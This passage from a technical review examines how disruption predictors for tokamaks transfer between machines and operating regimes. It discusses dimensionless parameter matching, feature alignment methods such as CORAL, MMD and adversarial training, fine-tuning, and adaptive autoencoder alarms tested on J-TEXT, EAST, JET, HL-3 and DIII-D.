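where n and T are the density and temperature at the edge. A plasma with an edge four times as hot can therefore be twice as dense before it reaches the same threshold. ITER's planned Greenwald fraction of 0.85 lies well within the range where existing machines have failed. But ITER's edge should be very hot, about 6 kiloelectronvolts or 70 million kelvin, so its ν*βq would be far below any failure in the dataset.

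An alarm based on the Greenwald fraction could thus stop many safe ITER discharges, while one based on ν*βq would rarely sound. If ν*βq predicts the limit correctly in ITER, the machine could run at higher density and produce more power than planned. If another mechanism takes over in such hot plasmas, the ν*βq alarm could miss it. Archived data cannot show which is the case, and Maris and colleagues urge caution about extrapolating to reactors.

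### Avoiding the limit on DIII-D

In *Prediction and real-time control of the tokamak L-mode density limit*, Maris, Rea and colleagues describe using the earlier measure, ν*β^0.4, to steer plasmas away from the L-mode limit. DIII-D's control system calculated its value during each discharge. When the measure passed a threshold, one controller lowered the target density and another raised the heating power in steps. Both actions reduce collisionality, the first by removing particles and the second by heating the edge.

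On each day of the experiment, the team first reproduced a discharge that ended in a density-limit disruption. One of these disrupted just before three seconds, but with the controllers on, a comparable plasma lasted until its planned shutdown. The controllers prevented disruption in 16 of 17 discharges. Warning signs appeared only during shutdown or when the team deliberately restricted the controllers' response.

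This experiment is stronger evidence than a replay of old data, because the plasma responded to the controllers' actions. However, only the risk measure was learned, and its training data included data from DIII-D, so the experiment did not test transfer to a new machine.

Slides by Maris, Rea and colleagues (2024), which share the title of their preprint, show a controlled plasma that reached the Greenwald limit and unexpectedly stayed stable even though its risk measure was high. The uncontrolled plasma had run into trouble at about 60% of the limit. The controlled plasma may have survived because its current was distributed in a stable way. Edge cooling starts the chain of events that leads to a disruption, but whether the chain continues may depend on core conditions that ν*β^0.4 does not include.

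### Why a complete match is rarely possible

Matching one ratio can make it impossible to match another. A wind-tunnel model at one-tenth scale needs ten times the air speed to reproduce the full-size aircraft's Reynolds number, the ratio of inertia to viscosity. For an aircraft flying at 50 metres per second, that means 500 metres per second. The model would be supersonic at that speed, so its ratio of air speed to the speed of sound would not match the aircraft's.

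Tokamaks face a similar conflict. Besides q, β and ν*, turbulence depends on the normalised gyroradius ρ*, the size of the circles that ions trace around field lines divided by the size of the plasma. For machines of the same shape,

ρ* ∝ √T/(aB), β ∝ nT/B², ν* ∝ naq/T²

Keeping ρ* constant requires T ∝ a²B². Keeping β constant as well requires n ∝ 1/a². Substituting both into the third relation, with q fixed, gives B ∝ a^(−5/4), so a smaller machine needs a stronger field. DIII-D is about 3.7 times smaller than ITER, which has a field of 5.3 tesla. To match all four ratios, DIII-D would need a field of about 27 tesla, but the strongest field in the five-machine dataset of 2026 is 7.6 tesla.

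Even if such a field were available, ITER's Greenwald fraction would be about 39% higher than DIII-D's. Under these rules the current varies as a^(−1/4), so the Greenwald fraction varies as a^(1/4).

An operator can instead leave one ratio unmatched. At 2 tesla, DIII-D could match ITER's q, β and ν*, but its ρ* would be almost six times as large. Whether this mismatch matters depends on the type of failure. Zhu found that matching only the safety factor and poloidal beta improved predictions across machines, which suggests that a partial match can be useful.

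### Sensors, walls and self-heating

A developer can match only what the sensors measure. Maris and colleagues had to leave 13 density-limit discharges from EAST out of their collisionality analysis because the necessary edge measurements were missing. A new machine could have the same problem, particularly if its edge sensors are not ready for the first discharges. Dimensionless parameters also don't capture differences in sensor noise or position, so developers often try to align the statistics of the signals instead.

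Wall material can also make the calculated collisionality misleading. Atoms knocked off the wall enter the plasma and increase the rate of collisions, especially if they are heavy and highly charged. Maris and colleagues lacked the measurements to correct for this across their machines, so they assumed pure deuterium. Two plasmas with the same calculated collisionality may therefore have different true values if one machine has a carbon wall and the other a tungsten wall.

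Self-heating adds another ratio to match, the alpha particles' share of the total heating, and existing machines cannot match it at any field or current. If fusion power is Q times the external heating, this share is Q/(Q + 5), or two-thirds at ITER's goal of Q = 10. In experiments with deuterium alone, the share is close to zero. JET has used deuterium and tritium, but its fusion power never exceeded the external heating, so the share stayed below one-sixth.

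### Same ratios, different failures

The Pi theorem does not establish whether a developer's list of ratios is complete, so two plasmas can match in every listed ratio and still fail for different reasons. *Disentangling Core and Edge Mechanisms of the Density Limit* (2025) examined DIII-D plasmas with negative triangularity, a cross-section shaped like a reversed D. The study attributes their density limit in the low-confinement regime to a combination of edge radiation and core turbulence. Matching only edge parameters could therefore leave the core turbulence unmatched.

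This may be consistent with the 2026 result that radiation inputs brought no improvement, because an input can be part of the cause and still add nothing to a prediction if other inputs already carry the same information. But control requires identifying the cause, because that determines whether the controller should reduce the radiation or the turbulence.

The density-limit datasets also contain only one family of failures. Maris and colleagues removed discharges ended by impurities, a loss of heating power or an unrelated instability, so that they could study the density limit in isolation. A reactor's protection system must handle those failures too. A falling flake of tungsten or a failed power supply can end a discharge whose q, β and ν* are all well within the safe range.

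## Aligning the statistics of features

In feature alignment, the developer transforms a model's inputs, or the features inside a neural network, until source and target data have similar statistics, and trains the predictor on the result. This takes less knowledge than matching physical parameters, which requires an engineer to know which ratios govern a failure and to have sensors that measure them. Many alignment methods need only unlabelled target data, which a machine can collect without a single failure.

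### Correlation alignment

Sun, Feng and Saenko (2015), in *Return of Frustratingly Easy Domain Adaptation*, introduced a method so simple that it fits in four lines of code. Correlation alignment, or CORAL, starts from features with a mean of zero in both source and target. It then compares their covariance matrices, C_S and C_T, which hold the variance of each feature on the diagonal and the covariance of each pair of features elsewhere. CORAL multiplies every source example by

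A = C_S^(−1/2) · C_T^(1/2)

The first factor "whitens" the source data, which removes correlations between features and gives each a variance of 1. The second factor gives the whitened data the target's covariance. The developer trains an ordinary classifier on the transformed source examples, with their original labels, and applies it directly to the target data.

Take two uncorrelated features with variances of 4 and 1 in the source and 1 and 9 in the target:

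C_S = diag(4, 1), C_T = diag(1, 9), A = diag(1/2, 1) · diag(1, 3) = diag(1/2, 3)

CORAL halves the first feature and triples the second, so a source example at (2, 1) moves to (1, 3) and stays one standard deviation above the mean on both features. The published code first adds 1 to each variance to keep the calculation stable when some features are redundant. This changes the factors to 0.63 and 2.24, so the source variances become 1.6 and 5, only part of the way to the target's 1 and 9.

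Here, dividing each feature by its own standard deviation would have worked just as well. CORAL becomes useful when the correlations differ between source and target, the change that Zhu and colleagues blamed for poor predictions at high performance. Suppose two features with a variance of 1 have a correlation of 0.9 in the source and 0 in the target. CORAL stretches the difference between them 3.2-fold and shrinks their sum by about a quarter. A source example at (0.5, −0.5) moves to about (1.6, −1.6), where the source had almost no data, but keeps its old label. If that label was "safe", the predictor learns that (1.6, −1.6) is safe, although the covariances provide no evidence for or against that.

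Whitening both data sets might seem simpler, but Sun and colleagues warn against it, because source and target may vary along different combinations of features. Sun, Feng and Saenko (2016), in *Correlation Alignment for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, extended CORAL to neural networks. Instead of transforming the data once, the developer adds a penalty to the training error:

penalty = ‖C_S − C_T‖² / 4d²

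where d is the number of features and the numerator is the sum of the squared differences between matching entries. For the two matrices above, the penalty is (3² + 8²)/16, or about 4.6. Training then favours internal features whose covariances agree.

### Comparing whole distributions

CORAL aligns only the covariances of features. A feature that is always −1 or +1, with equal probability, has the same mean and variance as one that follows N(0, 1), so CORAL would treat them as already aligned.

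Maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, can tell them apart. It uses a kernel k, a function that measures how similar two readings are. One example is exp(−(x − y)²/2), which equals 1 for identical readings and approaches 0 for distant ones. If x and x′ are random source readings and y and y′ random target readings, then

MMD² = E k(x, x′) + E k(y, y′) − 2 E k(x, y)

where E means the average. If the two distributions are the same, a source reading is on average as similar to a target reading as to another source reading, and the terms cancel. For the two features above, MMD² is 0.5677 + 0.5774 − 2 × 0.5507, or about 0.044. With a suitable kernel, called characteristic, MMD separates any two different distributions, as *A Kernel Two-Sample Test Invariant under Group Action* (2026) explains. The choice of kernel matters, because Sun and colleagues point out that MMD with a quadratic kernel closely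 resembles CORAL.

Another approach trains a second classifier to do the comparing. Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, divide the network into three parts:

1. A feature extractor turns each input into a set of features.
2. A label predictor estimates the outcome from those features and learns from the labelled source data.
3. A domain classifier guesses from the same features whether the input came from the source or the target.

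Training adjusts the extractor to make the label predictor more accurate and the domain classifier less accurate. A "gradient reversal layer" in front of the domain classifier passes the features forward unchanged but multiplies the gradient that comes back by a negative number, so training changes the extractor to make the two data sets harder to distinguish.

The domain classifier's error rate ε also measures the remaining distance, as 2(1 − 2ε). An error of 10% gives a distance of 1.6, and an error of 50%, no better than guessing, gives zero. This approximates the distance d in the error bound of Ben-David and colleagues. Alignment can reduce d but does not necessarily reduce λ, as Ganin and colleagues accept.

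### How alignment matches the wrong classes

When the classes swap, as in case (c) earlier, the inputs already match perfectly and the alarm is still nearly always wrong. Less extreme changes can have a similar effect. The covariances diag(4, 1) and diag(1, 9) could arise as follows, with failures and safe cases equally common:

- In the source, the first feature averages 1.73 for failures and −1.73 for safe cases, and the second is noise.
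- In the target, the second feature averages 2.83 for failures and −2.83 for safe cases, and the first is noise.

The variance around each average is 1. CORAL matches the overall covariances exactly, but a predictor trained on the transformed source data relies on the first feature, so its error is 4% in the source and 50% in the target.

A difference in failure rates between source and target also causes errors. If half the source samples are failures, a predictor that identifies them perfectly flags half the samples. If training has made the target's features indistinguishable from the source's, the predictor must also flag half the target samples. When only 5% of those are failures, at least 45 of every 100 target samples are false alarms, and closer alignment makes this result more certain.

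The usual remedy is to align each class separately, comparing source failures with target failures and source safe cases with target safe cases. *Transfer Adaptation Learning* (2019), a survey, describes the related criticism that a single domain classifier aligns the overall distributions and ignores the separate clusters within them. Aligning by class removes the problem with failure rates, but it requires labelled failures from the target and must compare the right statistics. In the two-feature example, each class has the same covariance in source and target, and only the averages differ. CORAL applied to each class would therefore correct nothing, whereas MMD would detect the mismatch.

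### From J-TEXT to EAST with ten disruptions

Shen and colleagues tested both forms of CORAL by treating J-TEXT as the existing tokamak and EAST as the new one. They first reduced 90 sensor channels on J-TEXT and 65 on EAST to the same 25 features, using formulas based on physics. For example, they took the strength and frequency of the strongest oscillation from the magnetic probes. They calculated how many times the disturbance repeats around the ring from the phase difference between two probes a known angle apart. J-TEXT's X-ray array supplied 30 channels and EAST's supplied 20, so they described each array by how spread out, lopsided and peaked its readings were. Because researchers write these formulas by hand, the extraction step needs no training data from the new machine.

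The J-TEXT training set contained 1,354 discharges, of which 188 were disruptive. EAST contributed 100 safe discharges and 10 disruptive ones. Shen and colleagues tested each predictor on 360 other EAST discharges, half of them disruptive, and counted any alarm less than 30 milliseconds before the current quench as a miss.

| Training data and method | AUC | True positive rate | False positive rate |
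|---|---|---|---|
| J-TEXT only | 0.642 | not given | not given |
| J-TEXT and 110 EAST discharges, mixed | 0.764 | 73.3% | 27.8% |
| The same, CORAL on all data together | 0.797 | 90.6% | 46.7% |
| The same, CORAL class by class | 0.890 | 90.0% | 25.6% |
| 1,896 EAST discharges, no J-TEXT | 0.936 | 93.3% | 16.1% |

Aligning all the data together added 0.033 to the AUC of simple mixing, and aligning class by class added 0.126, so most of the gain depended on knowing which EAST discharges had disrupted.

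The alarm thresholds used to get these rates ranged from 0.01 for mixed data to 0.93 for the full EAST model. Shen and colleagues appear to have chosen them using the EAST test results. A new machine would have no such results, so its first alarms would probably be less accurate.

After simple normalisation, 14 of the 25 features had similar distributions on the two machines in safe data, but only nine did in disruptive data. Applying CORAL to each class separately raised the number for disruptive data to 17. The result before CORAL seems to conflict with Zhu and colleagues' view that plasmas near disruption behave alike across machines while safe ones differ. The normalisation may explain part of the conflict, because most samples are safe and so largely determine the mean and spread used to rescale each feature.

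Shen and colleagues also compared how each feature affected the predicted risk in the transferred models and in the full EAST model. Class-by-class CORAL agreed with the full model on 16 features, compared with 11 for mixing. All the transferred models misjudged the effects of four features that describe the plasma's displacement. Before a disruption, J-TEXT's plasma tends to drift outwards and EAST's inwards, perhaps because their control systems differ. This is a partial reversal on real machines, and ten labelled disruptions were not enough for CORAL to correct it.

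In a follow-up, Shen used no EAST discharges. Cleaner J-TEXT labels and better features, such as the Greenwald fraction, gave an AUC of only 0.67. Supplying an estimate of each EAST feature's mean and standard deviation raised it to 0.90, though the false positive rate was still about 30% at a true positive rate of 90%. The estimates could be rough, since the method tolerated standard deviations from half to five times the reference value in Shen's sensitivity test. Much of the benefit of alignment between these two machines may therefore come from getting the basic scale of the features right.

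In *Cross-tokamak disruption prediction via domain adaptation and generalization*, Xue, Zheng and colleagues compared several methods on one task. They trained on 1,021 discharges from J-TEXT, 474 from HL-2A and either 20 or none from EAST, then tested on 506 from EAST. When they trained without EAST data, they aligned J-TEXT with HL-2A, hoping that features common to those two machines would carry over to EAST.

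| Method | AUC with 20 EAST discharges | AUC with none |
|---|---|---|
| Mixing | 0.794 | 0.801 |
| MMD, class by class | 0.849 | 0.812 |
| Adversarial training | 0.872 | 0.834 |
| Whitening each machine's inputs | 0.814 | not tested |
| Whitening and adversarial training | 0.821 | not tested |
| Whitening and MMD | 0.799 | not tested |

Simply mixing in the 20 EAST discharges, which made up about 1% of the training set, did not improve performance. Adversarial training had a higher AUC than MMD, but the difference in alarms was small. The published rates imply a test set of 190 disruptive and 316 safe discharges, on which adversarial training caught one more disruption than MMD and raised five more false alarms.

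Adding whitening made both methods worse. Xue and colleagues conclude that aligning the inputs removes differences between machines but also discards information about disruptions, and that alignment works best on the network's internal features.

### Negative transfer

Borrowed data can also reduce accuracy on the target, an effect called negative transfer. Zheng and colleagues found an apparent case with PhyDANet (2025), a network that combines alignment with physical knowledge. It aligns all the data through adversarial training and each class through MMD. A "physical loss" penalises predictions that conflict with known limits on density and the safety factor. Another variant must also reconstruct known warning signs, such as those of tearing modes, from its internal features.

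The tests again moved from J-TEXT to EAST. In each EAST sample, half the discharges were disruptive.

| Training data | Physical loss | With reconstruction | No physics guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 EAST discharges | 0.836 | 0.804 | 0.799 |
| 2 EAST and 1,021 J-TEXT | 0.803 | 0.776 | 0.809 |
| 20 EAST discharges | 0.890 | 0.905 | 0.876 |
| 20 EAST and 1,021 J-TEXT | 0.945 | 0.948 | 0.921 |

Zheng and colleagues do not name the measure in this table. A poster on the same work, *J-TEXT's Efforts on Disruption Prediction of Future Rectors* by Zheng, Ai and colleagues, describes the result with 20 EAST discharges as a true positive rate above 94%. If the scores are true positive rates, they do not measure false alarms.

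Adding the J-TEXT data raised the score with physical loss from 0.890 to 0.945 when 20 EAST discharges were available, but lowered it from 0.836 to 0.803 when there were only two. Alignment itself requires target data, and a poor estimate of the target's statistics distorts every source example. Borrowed data can therefore hurt when the target has little data of its own, which is when one would expect it to help most.

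Suppose a developer shifts all the source failures so that their average on one feature matches the target's. Target failures vary between discharges with a standard deviation of 1, and the true averages of the two machines differ by 0.6. Without the shift, the squared error in the average is 0.36. Matching the source data to a single target failure gives an expected squared error of 1, because the shift includes whatever was unusual about that one discharge. With ten target failures, the expected squared error falls to 0.1. In this example, alignment needs at least three target failures to improve on leaving the data alone, and adding source data does not reduce that number.

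Zheng and colleagues say that physical loss reduces the risk of negative transfer. Their table gives little support for this, because with two EAST discharges the J-TEXT data hurt only the models with physics guidance. Perhaps those models already had better information than one disruption could provide, and the badly aligned data made them rely on it less, while the unguided model had less of this information to begin with. The differences are also small, and with only one disruptive discharge in the training set, choosing a different one could change the scores considerably. Repeated tests with different pairs would be needed to confirm the effect.

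### Simulating the target's failures

If real failures are unavailable, a developer can try to simulate them. Liu and colleagues trained a predictor on EAST and tested it on J-TEXT, with simulated J-TEXT signals in place of labelled disruptions:

1. Simulate J-TEXT plasmas with NIMROD, a fluid-dynamics program for magnetised plasma. Injected impurities trigger the disruptions, and a small magnetic disturbance produces the stable cases.
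2. Calculate what J-TEXT's sensors would record. Placing the virtual sensors at 12 angles around the ring yields 12 training samples from each expensive simulation.
3. Make the signals look more like real measurements with Fourier domain adaptation. This splits each one-millisecond window into waves of different frequencies, each with an amplitude and a phase. It replaces the amplitudes with averages from real EAST disruptions and keeps the simulated phases, which Liu and colleagues expect to preserve the plasma's dynamics.
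4. Align the network's internal features with the CORAL penalty.

As they describe it, step 4 compares the simulated signals with experimental ones from J-TEXT. If the training followed that description, it needed unlabelled recordings from the target machine, which don't exist before that machine's first discharge.

Liu and colleagues report that the rate of accurate early warnings rose from 50% to 57% on 1,596 J-TEXT discharges. This rate is the overall accuracy across 296 disruptive discharges and 1,300 safe ones.

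| Training data | True positive rate | False positive rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAST only | 79% | 56% | 50% |
| EAST and untreated simulated signals | 92% | 73% | 39% |
| EAST and adapted simulated signals | 69% | 45% | 57% |

All three predictors are far from usable. An alarm that never sounded would have an accuracy of 81%, because 81% of the discharges were safe. The improvement in accuracy from 50% to 57% may also come mostly from the alarm sounding less readily. The more accurate predictor raised about 140 fewer false alarms but missed about 30 more disruptions, and the average of the two error rates fell only from 38.5% to 38%. Raising the original predictor's threshold might have had much the same effect.

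The adaptation corrected some of the errors caused by the untreated signals, which had made the predictor mistake stable plasma for a warning sign. Liu and colleagues attribute the limited gain to the small number of simulations they could run. Their simulated disruptions were also all triggered by impurities, whereas real ones have many kinds of trigger.

### From machines to regimes

All these experiments moved a predictor between machines. The transfer from J-TEXT to EAST includes some change of regime, because EAST has stronger heating and H-mode plasmas, but it also changes the size, wall and sensors. The closest test on a single machine followed the replacement of EAST's mixed wall with a fully metal one. *Disruption prediction on EAST with different wall conditions* (陈, 郭 and 沈, 2024) reports that a predictor trained on about 10,000 discharges had an AUC of 0.97 with the old wall and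 0.79 with the new. A network better at focusing on relevant signals reached 0.84, and transfer learning with a small number of new discharges raised that to 0.93. Shen and colleagues identify the alignment method as MMD. A modest amount of new data can therefore repair much of a large loss within one machine, but this test changed the wall and not the plasma's performance.

To apply these results to low and high performance on one tokamak, a developer must assume that aligned features imply the same risk in both regimes. That requires the causes of disruption to be broadly the same, and their warning signs to differ only in ways the chosen transformation can correct. The developer also needs enough high-performance data to estimate the transformation, including data from disruptions if the method aligns each class separately.

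Two regimes on the same machine share a wall and sensors, so fewer things change between them than between machines. This makes these assumptions more plausible in one respect, but it may also leave less for alignment to correct. Rescaling works well on differences in the scale and placement of sensors, which cause much of the mismatch between machines. Because more of the mismatch between regimes comes from the plasma itself, the gains from alignment between J-TEXT and EAST could overstate what it would achieve between regimes.

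Alignment can also remove a real difference in risk between regimes. Suppose discharges have an average Greenwald fraction of 0.5 at low performance and 0.8 at high performance, with a standard deviation of 0.1 in both, and the risk rises sharply at 0.9 in either regime. A predictor trained at low performance learns to raise the alarm at four standard deviations above the mean. If the developer normalises each regime separately, that threshold becomes 1.2 at high performance, well past the danger point. A physical ratio whose value has the same meaning in both regimes should keep its original scale, while a raw sensor reading may need alignment. Deciding which features to align requires physical knowledge or labelled failures.

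The labelled failures are the hardest data to obtain. Shen and colleagues' best result used ten disruptions from the target machine. Rea considers 1% the highest disruption rate a next-generation machine can accept. At that rate, collecting ten disruptions would take about 1,000 discharges, and the operators would have to run most of them before the aligned predictor was ready.

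## Reusing and updating a trained predictor

Developers can take a predictor trained on another machine or regime, use it from the start and correct it as new discharges arrive, instead of waiting for 1,000 discharges. This is useful only if each correction needs few or no failures from the new regime.

### Fine-tuning on a few discharges

A neural network's weights are the adjustable numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs. Training normally starts from random weights, but fine-tuning starts from weights learned on the source and trains the network a little further on labelled target data. The developer often freezes the lower layers, which extract general patterns such as oscillations, and retrains only the upper layers, which turn those patterns into a risk score. Freezing leaves fewer weights to fit, so the network is less likely to overfit a small data set.

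The right amount of retraining depends on how much target data there is. Suppose one weight is 2 in the source model, the value that best fits the target data is 5, and each training step closes 10% of the gap. After five steps the weight is 3.2, and after 50 it is 4.98. With hundreds of target disruptions, 5 is probably a good estimate, and the developer should train longer. With a single disruption, the 5 partly reflects whatever was unusual about that discharge, and stopping early keeps more of what the network learned from the source.

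An early test on tokamaks came from Zheng, Xue and colleagues (2022), in *Transferable Cross-Tokamak Disruption Prediction with Deep Hybrid Neural Network Feature Extractor*. They trained a network on 494 J-TEXT discharges, using 47 channels of raw signals. On J-TEXT it caught 96% of disruptions, with a false positive rate of 9%. They then compared six ways of predicting disruptions in 360 EAST discharges, half of them disruptive. From best to worst, these were:

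1. training from scratch on 1,896 EAST discharges, 355 of them disruptive
2. starting from the J-TEXT weights, freezing the lower layers and fine-tuning the rest on 20 EAST discharges, 10 of them disruptive
3. freezing all the J-TEXT layers that extract features and training a new final classifier on the same 20 discharges
4. training from scratch on the J-TEXT data mixed with the 20 EAST discharges
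5. training from scratch on the 20 EAST discharges alone
6. using the J-TEXT model unchanged

Fine-tuning on about 1% of the EAST discharges worked nearly as well as full training. It also beat the version with a new classifier, so the J-TEXT classifier must have contained something useful for EAST. Mixing the data helped little, probably because the J-TEXT examples far outnumbered the 20 from EAST.

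The ranking rests on one random choice of 20 discharges, and a different ten disruptions might have changed it. The full EAST model was also a slightly weak baseline. Its training data came from earlier campaigns than the test data, and Zheng and colleagues found that this gap had raised its false positive rate. Shen and colleagues, members of the same group, later wrote that data from J-TEXT alone were not diverse enough to pre-train a general model.

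### An alarm trained on safe discharges

Ten disruptions are still too many for a machine in its first months. *Cross-Tokamak Deployment Study of Plasma Disruption Predictors Based on Convolutional Autoencoder* (Ai, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) describes a predictor called E-CAAD that can start with none. It uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. E-CAAD compresses nearly 2,900 readings from more than 100 channels into 200 numbers. It can reconstruct the readings accurately only by exploiting regularities in its training data, so a network trained on safe plasma tends to reconstruct unfamiliar plasma badly. E-CAAD raises an alarm when the reconstruction error passes a threshold.

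For example, suppose that in safe discharges a second signal is always twice the first. An autoencoder can then store both as a single number and reconstruct the pair (1, 2) perfectly. A linear autoencoder would reconstruct the pair (1, −2) as (−0.6, −1.2), with a mean squared error of 1.6. The error is large because the second signal is no longer twice the first.

An ordinary autoencoder has no use for disruptions once they occur. E-CAAD can learn from them because its loss, the quantity that training minimises, treats the two classes in opposite ways. Write R for the reconstruction error of a sample, averaged over the diagnostics. In the version of the method from 2024, the loss is

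loss = (1/n) · [ Σ_safe R + α · (n_N/n_D) · Σ_precursor 1/R ]

where n_N is the number of safe samples, n_D the number of samples from the run-up to a disruption, and n their total. Training lowers R for safe samples and raises it for precursors. The effect is strongest on precursors that the network reconstructs too well, because the slope of 1/R is 10,000 times steeper at an error of 0.1 than at 10. If there are no precursors yet, the second sum drops out. The factor n_N/n_D keeps the balance between the classes constant as their numbers change, and the developer sets that balance through α.

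With plentiful data, the precursors made only a small difference. In a test on 200 disruptive and 200 safe EAST discharges, E-CAAD caught three more disruptions than the plain autoencoder and raised three fewer false alarms. On J-TEXT, it caught two more but raised four more false alarms. The larger benefit appeared when Ai and colleagues trained both predictors from scratch, adding one discharge at a time. E-CAAD needed fewer discharges to reach stable accuracy on both machines. After a single J-TEXT discharge, however, both predictors raised false alarms in 87% of safe cases, so a predictor for a new machine has to draw on an existing machine.

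They compared two ways of providing that help on EAST. Mixing J-TEXT data with the first EAST discharge gave the best initial results, with a true positive rate of 98.5% and a false positive rate of 27.5%, but the results then improved most slowly. Fine-tuning the network trained on J-TEXT reached stable accuracy first.

### Three steps for a changing machine

Ai, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Anomaly Detection Disruption Prediction Starting from First Discharge on Tokamak*, turned this into a procedure for a machine that has no data and keeps changing:

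1. Start with the weights of the network trained on J-TEXT.
2. Retrain after every discharge, giving recent discharges more weight and eventually dropping old ones.
3. Set a new alarm threshold for every discharge.

The third step is necessary because retraining changes the scale of the errors. The table shows the average reconstruction error in two EAST disruptions, one caused by a loss of vertical control and the other by impurities.

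| EAST discharges used in training | Vertical: normal phase | Vertical: precursor | Impurities: normal phase | Impurities: precursor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.57 | 33.2 | 5.08 | 42.9 |
| 1 | 0.23 | 19.8 | 0.97 | 18.6 |
| 200 | 0.07 | 9.4 | 0.37 | 15.6 |

The J-TEXT network could already distinguish the normal phase from the precursor phase, and retraining on one EAST discharge increased the relative difference between their errors. In the vertical disruption, the precursor error was 21 times the normal error before retraining, 85 times after one discharge and 138 times after 200. But the errors themselves shrank. A threshold of 10 would have suited the original network, but after 200 discharges the average precursor error in the vertical disruption was below 10.

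The method therefore calculates a reference threshold from the normal phase of the previous discharge:

threshold = max(2r, r + 8s)

where r is the mean reconstruction error and s its standard deviation. The first term leaves a margin after a very steady discharge, and the second allows for larger fluctuations after a disturbed one. If r is 0.5 and s is 0.05, the threshold is 1.0. The method then checks the first reading of the new discharge:

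| First reading | Response |
|---|---|
| Below 0.25 | Scale the threshold down for 100 ms, then recalculate it from the new discharge's own readings |
| 0.25–0.75 | Keep the threshold at 1.0 |
| 0.75–1.0 | Keep it at 1.0 for 100 ms, then recalculate it from the new discharge's own readings |
| 1.0 or more | Sound the alarm |

In the last case, operators check the machine. If they decide the new conditions are safe, the threshold for the next discharge rises by the difference between the first reading and r. For example, a first reading of 1.3 would raise the threshold from 1.0 to 1.8.

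Ai and colleagues replayed 350 EAST discharges from 2015 to 2019 in their original order. When alarms had to leave at least 20 milliseconds for mitigation, the updated predictor had a true positive rate of 85.88% and a false positive rate of 6.15%. These rates are consistent with alarms on 146 of 170 disruptive discharges and 11 of 179 safe ones. Of the other 24 disruptive discharges, 21 had alarms that came too late and three had alarms right at the start, which Ai and colleagues did not count as successes. In the earlier study, an E-CAAD model trained on ample EAST data had rates of 86.0% and 3.5%, so the updated predictor caught about as many disruptions but raised false alarms on nearly twice the share of safe discharges. If ten in 1,000 discharges were disruptive, the updated predictor would raise about 61 false alarms and nine correct ones.

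The procedure also adapted to an abrupt change. After the 200th discharge, EAST's operators reversed the direction of the main magnetic field. The reconstruction error jumped, then fell to a new steady level as discharges with the reversed field entered the training data.

Prediction "from the first discharge" needs some qualification, because the threshold carried over from J-TEXT was so low that the alarm sounded at the start of the first EAST discharge. On a live machine, the alarm would have ended that discharge immediately, whether or not it was about to disrupt. In their later work on disruption budgets, Zheng and colleagues acknowledge "a higher false alarm rate than acceptable" at the beginning of operation. They propose switching to PhyDANet, their physics-guided network, once a few labelled discharges are available.

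### Adaptive predictors at JET

JET researchers had faced the same problem earlier, after the machine switched to a metal wall. In *Adaptive Learning for Disruption Prediction in Non-Stationary Conditions*, Murari, Lungaroni and colleagues replayed 2,428 discharges from the first campaigns with that wall, 430 of them disruptive. Their predictor combined 440 decision trees. Its only inputs were the size of magnetic disturbances that have stopped rotating and the plasma's internal inductance, which rises as the current concentrates in the core. They trained the first version on five safe discharges and one disruption.

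The predictor was retrained only after selected discharges, because retraining after every one would have let safe examples swamp the disruptive ones. A disruption was added to the training set only if the predictor missed it or gave a late warning. After every alarm, the safe discharge that came before it was also added. Operators usually change conditions in small steps, so this discharge should show what safe plasma looks like close to the new conditions.

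The predictor performed much better when it forgot old examples. One of the better versions that kept all its examples caught 97% of disruptions with 4% false alarms. When Murari and colleagues kept only the last ten discharges in the training set, the best version caught over 99% with fewer than 1% false alarms. Its errors were two late alarms and one early alarm in 429 disruptions, and 15 false alarms in 1,993 safe discharges. At least ten of those false alarms came while operators were ramping down the current.

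These rates are far better than E-CAAD's on EAST, but the test was easier. The predictor ran on the same machine it was trained on, and an alarm counted as late only if it came 5 milliseconds or less before the current quench, compared with 20 on EAST and the roughly 50 that ITER needs. Murari and colleagues also tried many combinations of inputs, voting rules and memory lengths, and choosing the best one after seeing the results overstates the predictor's performance.

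If the best version followed the rules as described, only its two late alarms would have led it to add disruptions after the first. Surprisingly, its training set would usually have held about nine safe discharges and only one disruption. This suggests that the predictor's performance came mostly from the two signals, and that updating mainly kept the description of safe plasma current.

### Updating live alarms on HL-3 and DIII-D

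In *Implementing deep learning-based disruption prediction in a drifting data environment*, Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2025) trained a predictor on HL-3's two earliest campaigns. It reached an AUC of 0.940 on a later campaign with 72 disruptive and 240 safe discharges. Altered copies of real training examples, placeholders for missing signals, and a "predict-first" network together raised accuracy by up to 20%.

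The predict-first network has two parts. One forecasts the plasma's current, shape and density 20 milliseconds ahead, and the other estimates the risk of disruption from the difference between the forecast and what the sensors then measure. As with E-CAAD, a large error is a warning, but here it is a forecasting error. The forecasts may also get worse in a new regime, but developers can fine-tune the forecaster on one or two discharges. These can be safe discharges, because the forecaster learns how a plasma evolves and needs no labelled failures. In Yang and colleagues' tests beyond the training range, this network's accuracy fell more slowly than a standard predictor's.

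The team then used the predictor in two live campaigns, raising performance in stages:

- For operation at up to 1.6 million amperes, they trained it on 2,163 discharges that had never exceeded 1.15 million. An alarm started a rapid reduction of the plasma current instead of a gas injection. In one discharge, impurities triggered the alarm, and the plasma disrupted at 0.9 million amperes. Yang and colleagues estimate that it would otherwise have disrupted near 1.4 million, with about 2.4 times as much magnetic energy.
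- For operation at high pressure, they trained it on discharges with a normalised beta of up to 3.3, and alarms triggered gas injection. The predictor was right in 21 of 22 valid discharges.

This is direct evidence that a learned predictor can help protect a machine beyond its training range. But 22 discharges are too few to establish a low error rate, because one error in 22 is compatible with a true rate as high as 23%. The count also does not distinguish missed disruptions from false alarms.

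In a March 2026 experiment on DIII-D, a random forest retrained for a high-pressure scenario guided a feedback controller, so the experiment tested the updated predictor in a new scenario and for a new purpose at the same time. The original random forest, described in *A Machine Learning-based Real Time Disruption Predictor on DIII-D*, was trained on more than 5,000 discharges and gave over 100 milliseconds of warning. A random forest has no layers to freeze, so updating it generally means growing new trees. In June 2026, Rea said that the DIII-D team was still analysing the data and preparing a paper, and no published results appear to have followed. To show what the retraining contributed, the results would need to include similar discharges in which the old predictor guided the same controller.

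### The price of updating

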